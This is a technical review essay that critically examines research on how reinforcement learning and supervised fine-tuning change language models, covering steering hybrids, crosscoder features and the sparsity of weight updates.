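Venhoff and colleagues could reply that choosing when to try again is a heuristic, which is what they say training teaches. That is correct on their definitions. But to recheck a sum at the right time, a model has to detect that the sum may be wrong. Timing therefore includes detecting errors and judging whether an approach is likely to work. These are a large part of what people mean by reasoning, so the claim that training teaches only timing attributes more to training than it seems to.

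The categories are broad, though, so the base model must still do much of the reasoning. A push towards "Recalling Standard Equations" doesn't specify which equation to recall, and the base model has to carry out any calculation it is pushed towards. When a hybrid solves a problem that the base model alone got wrong, the algebra and arithmetic still come from the base model's weights. The objections about leaked information don't undermine this point, which is the best reason to think that the RL-trained models rely on steps their base models could already take.

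One could test where the timing comes from by replacing the reasoning model with a small classifier that predicts, from the base model's own activations, which category the reasoning model would have chosen. If the hybrid still did well, the base model would already contain the information about when to take each step, and training would only have connected that information to the model's behaviour. If the hybrid fell back to the base model's level, training would have added the judgement about what to do next. The classifier could plausibly work to some extent, since Sun, Dong and colleagues predicted the next step of a solution from base Llama's activations.

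### Why the distilled pairs recovered so little

The conclusion about distillation depends on a failure to steer the base model, which could have more than one cause. Training may have created mechanisms that the base model lacks, or the base model may already have them and the steering vectors were too crude to activate them.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has only five categories, so a single vector covers "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let me break this down step by step". These phrases express pausing, doubting and planning, and a vector trained on all three may not induce any of them well. The earlier jump from 0% to 65% on GSM8K came with the same two models and the same vectors, so results can also depend heavily on how a vector is applied. In the first version, Venhoff and colleagues suspected that smaller models had less clean steering directions.

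The distilled models also write very differently from their bases, which hurts the hybrid in another way. To choose a category, the reasoning model must read the base model's text. An Open-Reasoner-Zero model learned from its own attempts and probably still writes somewhat like its base, so this text resembles its own. A distilled model learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and a dictionary fitted to sentences like "Okay, so I need to figure out" may misclassify a base model's drier sentences. The hybrid would then choose the wrong steps even if the base model could perform the right ones.

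Venhoff and colleagues offer a second line of evidence. When they trained the category vectors, the final loss was far lower for the RL-trained models than for the others, which they take as a sign that the base model already had the mechanisms behind those steps. But the loss measures how improbable the reasoning model's sentences are under the base model. If the RL-trained models write more like their base models, the loss would have been lower before any steering. It would be fairer to compare how much each vector reduced the loss than to compare the final losses.

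The choice of base model explains less of the contrast. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both started from Qwen2.5-32B, but the hybrid worked better for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. So at least for that base, the difference comes from the training or the text used in it.

One could separate these two by training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate solutions written by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, then building a hybrid for the resulting model. High recovery would mean that the style of the text was the obstacle and that imitation itself doesn't install new mechanisms. Shi and colleagues applied both kinds of training to the same problems, so their comparison bears on this more directly than the nine pairs do.

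For now, the result for the RL-trained pairs is the stronger one, because when a hybrid solves more problems, the base model is the most likely source of much of the work. A lack of improvement may only mean that the experiment was not good enough.

### Backtracking in Llama

For example, Ward and colleagues couldn't make Llama-3.1-8B backtrack, and the final hybrid of Venhoff and colleagues recovers almost nothing on the same pair of base and reasoning models.

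The first version of Venhoff's paper had tried something close to Ward's experiment. Its list of categories for R1-Distill-Llama-8B included "Verifying Intermediate Steps", with the example "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?", and the team optimised a vector for this category in base Llama. Ward's vector came from averages and might not have been the best one for the base model, whereas Venhoff's was trained to work there.

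On MATH-500, this hybrid scored only 29.6%, compared with 27.8% for base Llama and 79.8% for the distilled model. On GSM8K, it scored 63.4%, up from the base model's 37.8%, which closed 56% of the gap to the distilled model. So steering can help base Llama solve more problems, at least easy ones, when the reasoning model helps choose the tokens. But on GSM8K the hybrid most often steered the base model towards planning, confirming earlier steps and calculating. The "Confirming Reasoning Steps" category covers sentences like "So that seems correct", in which the model approves a result without necessarily testing it. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the base model had begun to backtrack.

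The successes and failures in the two papers come from different kinds of model and different categories of reasoning step. The good results in the final version come from Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning, whose categories hardly involve backtracking. The failures include a distilled Llama model for which doubt and self-checking are separate categories. Llama may be harder to steer than Qwen, distillation may have created a circuit that the base model lacks, or backtracking may be harder to induce than calculation in any base model.

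These explanations predict different failures. If Llama is the cause, a hybrid for a Llama model trained only by reinforcement learning should also do badly. If backtracking is the cause, a vector optimised for backtracking in Qwen2.5-7B should also fail, even though that base model can be steered through the ordinary steps of a solution.

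## Features changed by reinforcement learning and by imitation on the same problems

The hybrids that Venhoff and colleagues built recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models and 11% for the others. The two groups also learned from different problems and for different lengths of time, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference.

Shi and colleagues largely remove these differences. They trained two copies of a base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and one by SFT. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

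| | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model learns from | Its own attempts, eight per problem | Solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B |
| Training signal | Whether the final answer is right | Each next token of a solution with the right answer |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | One | One |

The two copies were trained on different text, although the problems were the same. The SFT copy learned to imitate another model's solutions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of imitation from the effect of unfamiliar text. Fine-tuning a third copy on the base model's own correct solutions would separate the two.

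The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is also 50 times higher for SFT. If SFT changes the model more, its larger updates may be part of the reason. This is still a fair comparison of two ordinary training setups, because higher rates are common in SFT.

### Scores in mathematics and elsewhere

Reinforcement learning and imitation both improved performance in mathematics, and the two trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored only 2.2 points apart on MATH-500. Their scores differed much more on some tests of general knowledge, which neither copy had been trained for.

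| Test | Qwen3-4B: base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

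The largest loss is on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning generalizes while SFT causes forgetting. For this model and test, "preservation" would be more accurate than "generalization", since the score fell slightly after reinforcement learning.

On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning raised the CommonsenseQA score from 20.1 to 50.5. The questions have five options, so the base model did no better than guessing. But it answered 78.5% of SciQ questions correctly, so it probably has some common sense and may have failed mainly at selecting an option in the way the test requires. Practice at giving checkable answers could fix that without adding knowledge. The fall to 30.1 after SFT could likewise come partly from a new answering habit, such as a tendency to write a long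 solution first, and not only from lost knowledge.

### One dictionary for three models

Comparing each copy with the base in a separate two-model crosscoder doesn't show whether the two copies gained the same feature. If a feature is absent from the base and equally strong in both copies, it will appear as specific to the SFT model in one crosscoder and as specific to the RL-trained model in the other. Each crosscoder learns and numbers its own dictionary, so the results don't identify the two entries as the same feature.

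Shi and colleagues therefore train a single crosscoder on the base model $B$, the SFT model $S$ and the RL-trained model $R$ together:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{m \in \{B,S,R\}} W^{m}_{\text{enc}}a^{m} + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^{m} = W^{m}_{\text{dec}}f + b^{m}_{\text{dec}}$$

The loss has the same form as for two models, with a reconstruction error and a decoder-length penalty for each of the three. Their model attribution score (MAS) is a model's share of a feature's total decoder length:

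$$\text{MAS}^{m}_i = \frac{\|W^{m}_{\text{dec},i}\|_1}{\|W^{B}_{\text{dec},i}\|_1 + \|W^{S}_{\text{dec},i}\|_1 + \|W^{R}_{\text{dec},i}\|_1}$$

Here the length is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. A feature's three scores add up to 1, so a feature that all three models share equally scores 1/3 for each. A feature with lengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.8 for the SFT model and belongs mostly to it. The feature in the earlier example would score 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

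They trained the crosscoders on the middle layer of each model, using 200 million tokens of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and 200 million tokens of general text.

In the two-model crosscoders, most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5 under both methods, so both trained models shared most features with the base. The SFT crosscoder had many features above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable number near 0, which only the base model had. The reinforcement learning crosscoder had few at either end. The three-model crosscoder also attributed many features strongly to the SFT model and far fewer to the RL-trained one. The Llama models followed the same pattern.

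The crosscoder's length penalty, which can make a weak shared feature look exclusive to one model, could exaggerate this contrast. Shi and colleagues apply the penalty under both methods, so it wouldn't produce a contrast if the two copies had changed equally. But it exaggerates large differences in strength, and can make a strengthened feature look like a new one. For example, if the penalty removes 0.3 from every contribution, a feature that SFT raises from 0.3 to 1.0 looks new, while one that reinforcement learning raises from 0.5 to 0.6 gets a relative norm of only 0.6.

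The reasoning text adds a smaller bias. DeepSeek-R1's solutions probably resemble what the SFT copy learned to write more than what the RL-trained copy writes. A dictionary fitted to that text is therefore more likely to include the SFT copy's new features, and it may miss features that are active only in the RL-trained copy's own solutions. So SFT very likely changed the activations more than RL did, but how many features it actually created is uncertain.

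### Whether a second run would look the same

A difference between a trained model and its base model means little if two runs of the same training would differ from each other just as much. Shi and colleagues report one run of each method per base model, so their results cannot show how much runs vary. Agreement between research groups on the direction of an effect does not measure this variation either, as Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

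To measure that variation, they trained Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly on function calling, in which a model writes requests to outside software. They then ran each version on 500 passages of general text and recorded which features at layer 14 were active together with which features at layer 22. For each version they kept the set $E$ of the 10,000 strongest pairs, and defined the displacement between two versions as

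$$D = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

A displacement of 0 means that the two sets are identical. At 0.06, about 310 of the 10,000 pairs differ.

| Comparison | Displacement |
|---|---|
| SFT model and base | 0.0571–0.0615 |
| Two SFT runs | 0.0344–0.0381 |
| RL-trained model and base | 0.0338–0.0386 |
| Two RL runs | 0.0354–0.0394 |

The SFT models were clearly further from the base than from each other, but the RL-trained models were no further from the base than from each other, although they had learned the task. The size of the update doesn't explain this, because SFT trained only small added matrices (0.37% of the parameters) for 29 steps, while RL could change every weight for 100 to 300 steps.

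Chen and colleagues describe the second result as a failure to detect a shared change. Their RL runs differ in length, and one uses a different reward, which increases the variation between runs and makes a small shared change harder to detect. They also took their measurements on general text, where the effects of training on function calls may be small.

The strength of their statistical evidence depends on the number of runs, however large the displacements. If training had no effect beyond the differences between runs, the base model would be like one more run, and any of the $k + 1$ models could equally be the odd one out. The probability that the base is further from all $k$ runs than they are from each other would therefore be at most $1/(k+1)$. With four SFT runs, this limit is 1/5. Chen and colleagues later made 20 runs with the same result, which lowers it to 1/21.

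Training at larger scale fits the same pattern. Chen and colleagues also examined the public Tulu 3 models, which started as Llama-3.1-8B and went through SFT, then training on preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning. The overlap between the pair sets before and after SFT was 0.669. Before and after reinforcement learning it was 0.906 or 0.958, depending on the algorithm, and the two RL models had an overlap of 0.903 with each other. There is only one model per stage and algorithm, so this is a consistency check. Chen and colleagues also cite Rojas Nunez and others, who found that SFT disrupts the circuits formed by attention heads more than a reinforcement-learning method related to DeepSeek's does.

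Shi's result for SFT would therefore probably hold if the training were repeated. The evidence is weaker for the few features that seem specific to the RL-trained models, because a second run might produce different ones.

Even small changes from reinforcement learning can be concentrated in features related to reasoning. An informal model card, *OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder (layer 12, TopK k=64)*, reports that the features changed most by the reinforcement-learning stage of one small model were about twice as selective for reasoning text as those it did not change. The correlation was only 0.25, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement.

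### When the features change

Shi and colleagues also tracked how the features changed during training. They saved each model after every fifth of the run, trained a new two-model crosscoder on each saved version and the base, and listed the 50 features with the highest relative norm. The SFT lists had many features in common from early on, whereas consecutive lists under reinforcement learning shared almost none until near the end. They conclude that SFT quickly settles on its features, while reinforcement learning keeps replacing them.

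One difficulty is how to recognise the same feature in two lists. The crosscoders were separate, and Shi and colleagues themselves warn that feature 2026 in one need not correspond to feature 2026 in another. They don't explain how they matched features across checkpoints. If each dictionary had 32,768 features, as Baek and Tegmark's did, two unrelated lists of 50 would share on average

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{32{,}768} \approx 0.08$$

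features by number. The large overlap under SFT is far above that, so the dictionaries must have corresponded to some extent, perhaps because they began from the same random weights.

The lack of overlap under reinforcement learning may have a simpler explanation than continual exchange. Under SFT, the relative norms of the top 50 features are well separated from the rest, so a small error in them won't change the list much. Few features stand out this way under reinforcement learning. If the fiftieth has a relative norm of 0.58 and hundreds of others have 0.57, retraining the crosscoder could replace most of the list even if the language model had not changed.

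*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, tests for this kind of error in ordinary sparse autoencoders. Researchers often refit an autoencoder at each checkpoint, starting from the previous fit, and interpret the movement of its features as learning. The control refits the autoencoder on a frozen model. For one layer and one type of autoencoder, the release reports a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after correcting for inactive features, which appears to be the share of the measured movement that refitting alone produces. The same control for crosscoders would show how much of the turnover comes from the dictionary.

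Du and colleagues avoid refitting altogether. They pooled activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints, trained one autoencoder on the pool, and then kept it fixed. A feature has the same direction at every checkpoint, so only its activation can change:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i(\text{final}) - \bar{f}_i(\text{base})$$

Features changed smoothly across 13 checkpoints, with most of the changes in about ten features and no wholesale replacement of one set of features by another. About 86% of the total increase in activation came within the first 50 steps. Changes were larger near the output, with the largest being 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

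That is nearly the opposite of a slow search for features, but the two measurements differ in important ways. Du and colleagues looked at a late layer of an instruction-tuned model, mostly found formatting features, and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning begins. Shi and colleagues looked at the middle layer. Formatting could change in the first training steps while a slower change continues elsewhere. That would fit the later gains in correctness that Du and colleagues saw in longer training. The evidence is stronger for the early change in formatting than for the slower change.

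*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders jointly on three checkpoints from the same pretraining run, for example after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Training a crosscoder this way on checkpoints from reinforcement learning would give them a shared dictionary, so their features would not need to be matched afterwards.

### The features said to control generalization

To explain the gains outside mathematics, Shi and colleagues looked for features that help on every task. For each of five general tests, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right, which they call generalization-critical samples. They ran both models on these questions, took the activations at the final token, and scored each feature by its average increase:

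$$\text{Score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{G}}\left[f^{\,\text{RL}}_i(x) - f^{\,\text{base}}_i(x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of critical questions. For each of the five tests, they listed the features that scored at least 20% of the highest score, then kept only those on all five lists. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. The lists overlapped heavily, some by more than 80%, which they take as evidence of a mechanism that doesn't depend on the task.

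But the selection doesn't compare these questions with any others. A feature that reinforcement learning makes more active on every multiple-choice question, including those both models get right, would also be selected. Prompts for such tests also tend to end in similar ways, often with a word like "Answer:", and such a feature would show up at the final token. The overlap between tasks could reflect this common format. A simple check would be to score the same features on questions that the base model already answered correctly.

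The critical questions don't always reflect a real gain either, because they include only those the model answered correctly after reinforcement learning but not before. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.5 points lower after reinforcement learning, so it must have lost more questions than it gained.

Shi and colleagues then set the features to zero in the RL-trained model and raised each one to a fixed activation of 3.0 in the base model. They repeated this on two tests not used to choose the features, LogiQA (logic) and PIQA (everyday physics). The table gives the percentage of critical questions that changed from right to wrong after zeroing, or from wrong to right after amplifying. The last column shows the score expected from random guessing.

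| Test | Lost after zeroing: 4B, 7B | Gained after amplifying: 4B, 7B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2, 21.9 | 36.3, 12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9, 24.4 | 36.0, 24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | 21.2, 23.8 | 21.2, 14.3 | 20–25 |
| SciQ | 14.0, 44.4 | 38.0, 55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3, 20.0 | 33.3, 40.0 | About 25 |
| LogiQA | 24.5, 24.0 | 23.3, 24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | 17.6, 11.8 | 28.2, 32.9 | 50 |

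These effects look large, but their direction follows from how the questions were chosen. Zeroing features can only lower the RL-trained model's score on the critical questions, since it starts at 100%, and amplifying them can only raise the base model's score, which starts at 0%. Any intervention that made the base model change its answers haphazardly would also raise its score.

Half of the 14 gains are no better than random guessing would achieve. The features could still have an effect, since a model that corrects a few wrong answers for good reasons but keeps most of them would also score low. The gains on SciQ are well above guessing, as is the smaller model's gain on CommonsenseQA. But when a model's first choice is wrong, its second is often right, so even a haphazard change that moves the model off its first choice might beat guessing.

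Scores on the whole test would show whether amplifying helps. Suppose a base model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 150 of its errors are critical. If amplifying corrects 36% of those errors, the model gains 54 correct answers. If it also makes 10% of the 600 correct answers wrong, the model loses 60 and its overall score falls.

The other missing control is a comparison with random features, which appears in neither the main experiments nor the appendix of Shi and colleagues' paper. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) show in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* why scores can be misleading without it. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Replacing the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them, without targeting any feature, raised its rate of correct tool choices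 from 19% to 50% on average over 48 crosscoders.

They also found that amplifying one feature reserved for the trained model raised correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. This suggests that reinforcement learning can leave a model with features that have strong effects when the task requires an unfamiliar output, such as the specially marked tool call here. However, their crosscoder reserves some features for each model by design, so finding model-specific features is not in itself evidence that training created them.

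Fujisawa and Kondo ran the missing control in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They used a similar pair, Qwen3-4B and a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning with small added matrices. The features that looked specific to the trained model recurred when they retrained the crosscoder. But in 100 paired tests, removing those features did not have a detectably more specific effect on the task than removing random features of matched magnitude.

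They selected features by how specific each was to one model, whereas Shi and colleagues selected their final sets by increased activity on chosen questions. A feature shared by both models could meet Shi's criterion but not theirs, so this result doesn't refute Shi's. When Du and colleagues removed a small set of arithmetic features from their trained model, mathematical accuracy fell substantially, while removing matched random or formatting features hardly affected it. Until someone runs the same test on the sets of 50 and 16 features, it is reasonable to believe that those features affect answers, but not that they control generalization.

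### Imitation can also reuse old features

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, reports that SFT on written reasoning teaches the model to reason with features already present in the base model and suppresses features that only the base model has. This is evidence against the inference that imitation builds new reasoning skills and reinforcement learning does not, even if SFT creates many features.

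The workshop study separated these effects by blocking gradients, which determine how training changes a network, for one group of features at a time. The model learned no reasoning when gradients were blocked for the shared features, but it still learned to reason when they were blocked for the base-only features. The gain in reasoning therefore didn't require suppressing the base-only features, even though ordinary SFT suppressed them. Steering base models with the relevant features improved performance by 3.46%, which modestly supports the claim that these models already had the ability to reason.

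The two studies' findings on suppression agree, since Shi and colleagues also find base-model features that are missing after SFT. The findings on construction seem to conflict, but Shi's method counts the features that differ between models, while gradient blocking tests which features the reasoning gain depends on. SFT could add many features for the teacher's phrasing and layout while improving the model's mathematics through features the base model already had.

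Chen's results make that reading more plausible. Most of the feature links that SFT weakened but reinforcement learning kept led to a single feature for numbers, whitespace and markup. A large, reproducible change inside a model can have little to do with the skill that training was meant to teach.

Researchers could test this account on Shi's models. If it is right, removing the features specific to the SFT copy should change how it writes but leave most of its mathematical ability intact, while removing the shared features that SFT made more active should hurt that ability much more. If the mathematics turned out to depend on the specific features, that would be good evidence that imitation had built something new. A useful second experiment would be to stop SFT from suppressing base-only features, to see whether Qwen2.5-7B can learn the mathematics and still keep close to its 77.6 on CommonsenseQA.

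## How much of the network reinforcement learning changes

Shi's crosscoders suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's features less than imitation does, but the dictionary can distort that comparison. Comparing the weights needs no dictionary, and it shows that reinforcement learning usually changes fewer parameters than SFT does. Whether the small size of the change means the model learned nothing new depends on what counts as a change and on how much a small change can do.

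### Counting unchanged parameters

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measure update sparsity, the share of parameters that are the same before and after training:

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the parameters before and after training, $n$ is the number of parameters, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. The researchers treat differences of up to 0.00001 as zero.

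Across ten pairs of published models, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same during reinforcement learning, compared with only 6–15% during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's parameters unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The 14% that changed is about 94 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly. Six of the ten models come from preference methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two existing answers. Only four models learned from their own attempts, and this training left between 68.5% and 86.0% of their parameters unchanged. Both figures above 90% come from preference methods, as does the lowest figure, 53%, for a model that appears only in the appendix.

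The result for R1-Zero needs extra caution because DeepSeek released the weights of both models in an 8-bit format. Mukherjee and colleagues describe all their models as 16-bit, so they presumably converted the weights first, but conversion cannot restore detail lost in 8-bit rounding. Coarser rounding generally hides more small changes, so the share of unchanged weights might be lower in the versions DeepSeek used during training.

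Reinforcement learning changed nearly all weight matrices throughout the network to a similar extent, except in the normalization layers, which rescale activations and hardly changed. The updates also had almost full rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. In the four models checked, the average rank of the updates was more than 99% of the maximum.

### Training only the parameters that changed

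To test whether the unchanged parameters matter for training, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and listed the parameters that had changed. They then retrained the starting model on the same data, updating only those parameters. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, which trains on the model's own attempts and also rewards intermediate steps.

The restricted runs did at least as well as the full ones. With PRIME, the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 after restricted training and 69.8% after full training. With DPO, the average over five tests was 41.9% after restricted training and 40.3% after full training. The two PRIME models ended with the same values for 90.5% of their parameters, and the two DPO models for 94.0%. When the researchers ignored differences of up to 0.0001, all the parameters matched.

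This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the frozen parameters match automatically: neither run changed them. In the PRIME run that the paper describes in most detail, about 80% of the parameters ended unchanged. If the same share was frozen here, the share of trainable parameters that matched was only

$$\frac{0.905 - 0.80}{0.20} \approx 0.53$$

or about half. The perfect match at the looser tolerance is weak evidence too. At the learning rate they used, 0.0000005, a parameter needs about 200 updates in the same direction to move by 0.0001. Many parameters may never have moved that far from their starting values, in which case the untrained model would pass much of the same test.

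The scores are better evidence because they show that a model can learn as much by changing only this subset as by changing the whole network. However, the researchers could identify the subset only by running the full training first.

They also tested whether different runs change the same parameters. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the parameters. About 60% of the parameters changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the two sets were unrelated. These seem to have been DPO runs. They started from the same model as the released Tulu 3 DPO model, whose training changed only 18.6% of the parameters. So even with the same method and starting point, the number of parameters changed depends a great deal on ordinary training settings.

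### What 16-bit storage hides

A parameter can have the same value in two published files even though training moved it. Most open models use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Seven bits allow 128 values between one power of two and the next. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, the distance between neighbouring values is therefore

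$$2^{e-7}$$

A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where the values that can be stored are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. Computers round to the nearest of these values, so the weight has to move about half that distance, or 0.00006, before the stored value changes.

Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides the recent average of a weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size. If the gradient keeps the same sign, each update moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.000001, the number of updates before the stored value moves is

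$$\frac{0.000061}{0.000001} \approx 61$$

Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so these small steps accumulate. But they accumulate much more slowly if the gradient keeps changing sign. After $N$ steps in random directions, a weight is typically about $\sqrt{N}$ steps from where it began, so moving 61 steps away takes about $61^2$, or 3,700, updates. An unchanged weight may therefore have received thousands of updates that mostly cancelled out.

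Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how rounding affects single updates. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. At each update, about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. The median weight in such models has a magnitude between 0.01 and 0.018, so the weight in the example above is typical.

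Most parameters therefore receive a training signal at every step, but counting changes in the stored values doesn't show this. Rounding may also explain why normalization layers hardly changed. Their parameters are typically much larger than ordinary weights, and larger bf16 values are spaced further apart, so small updates are more likely to be rounded away.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of rounding in *The Path Not Taken* by raising the learning rate, which makes each update large enough to survive rounding. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and others in which 32-bit storage removed most of the sparsity without improving the model's performance.

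Mukherjee's fixed tolerance adds another distortion by treating 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although they are more than 100 bf16 steps apart. Zhu and colleagues instead scale the tolerance to the size of the weights and make it so small that a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical before and after training. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT.

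The two kinds of training still differ, but the figures for reinforcement learning can drop sharply. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the fixed tolerance to two of the models that Zhu's team measured. (This is a different Wu from the one who made the earlier point about answers with zero probability.) The table combines their results with Mukherjee's check of a much stricter tolerance.

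| Trained model | Training | Unchanged, ignoring differences up to 0.00001 | Unchanged, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B-KTO | Preference method | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | Reinforcement learning | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on a distilled model | 77.4% | 53.8% |
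| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on a distilled model | 70.3% | 45.5% |

For four of the six models, the choice of tolerance alone makes a difference of about 24 to 28 percentage points. Even the strict column omits any change that bf16 rounding hides.

### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. If every weight received an equally steady push, the small steps would add up in the 32-bit copy and most stored values would eventually change. Something must make some weights move further than others, and it seems to be the same from run to run. The team compared five models trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. In one layer that they examined closely, 55–60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changes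 also formed stripes along certain rows and columns of the weight matrices.

They explain the pattern with the structure that pretraining leaves in the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 pieces, its singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The pieces with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the principal directions, which affect the output most. Zhu argues that each reinforcement learning update changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. This limits how far the weights can move and steers them away from the principal directions, where even a small step would change the output a lot. Rounding then hides the smallest changes. SFT has no such limit, so it changes the principal directions too.

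The limit takes the following form. If an update changes the output distribution by at most $K$, measured as a KL divergence, and the output is sensitive to every direction of the update by at least $\mu$, then for small $K$

$$\|\Delta W\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

The bound covers a single update, and training takes thousands. It is also loose when $\mu$ is small, which is the case in the insensitive directions where, according to the theory, most of the movement should occur. The bound makes it plausible that each step is small, but we can infer little from it about the total distance moved during training.

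The measurements support the theory better than the bound does. Two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one by reinforcement learning and one by SFT, had matching scores in mathematics. Reinforcement learning left 68.3% of the weights unchanged and hardly rotated the principal directions, while SFT left 18.8% unchanged and rotated them much more.

It is harder to tell whether the structure of the matrix or simply the size of each weight determines where changes appear. Zhu and colleagues found that the changes overlap with small weights more than chance would predict, and with weights that are important to the principal directions less. But small weights also need the least movement before their stored value changes. Suppose that 60% of the smaller half of the weights change in any given run, and 14% of the larger half. Then 37% change overall, and if two runs are otherwise unrelated, the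 share of one run's changes that recur in the other is

$$\frac{(0.60^2 + 0.14^2)/2}{0.37} \approx 0.51$$

which is well above the 37% expected by chance, although the runs have nothing in common except the sizes of the starting weights. Both Mukherjee's and Zhu's chance levels ignore this effect. Comparing weights of equal size would show how much of the overlap remains.

Zhu's test of the cause has a similar weakness. The team rotated the weights in some attention layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the function each layer computed, then trained the model by reinforcement learning. The positions of the changed weights no longer matched those of an ordinary run in the rotated layers, but still did in the untouched layers. This is good evidence that the pattern depends on the pretrained weights. However, rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights, and it would move the same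 functional change to different positions. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the principal directions from that of weight size.

Restricting training to one group of weights is a more practical test. Zhu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
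|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal weights only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal weights | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small weights only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small weights and non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| A random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest scores, as the theory predicts. But it came within about four points of full training, even though reinforcement learning normally changes these weights little. The model can therefore learn through weights other than those that change in an ordinary run.

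### Learning rate, training data and length

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute update sparsity mainly to the training text. They argue that a model needs little adjustment when it learns from answers it was already likely to write, whether through reinforcement learning or SFT. In their experiments, SFT on a Qwen model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the parameters unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from a reference model had little effect. In a model trained with DeepSeek's method, 69.8% of the parameters stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

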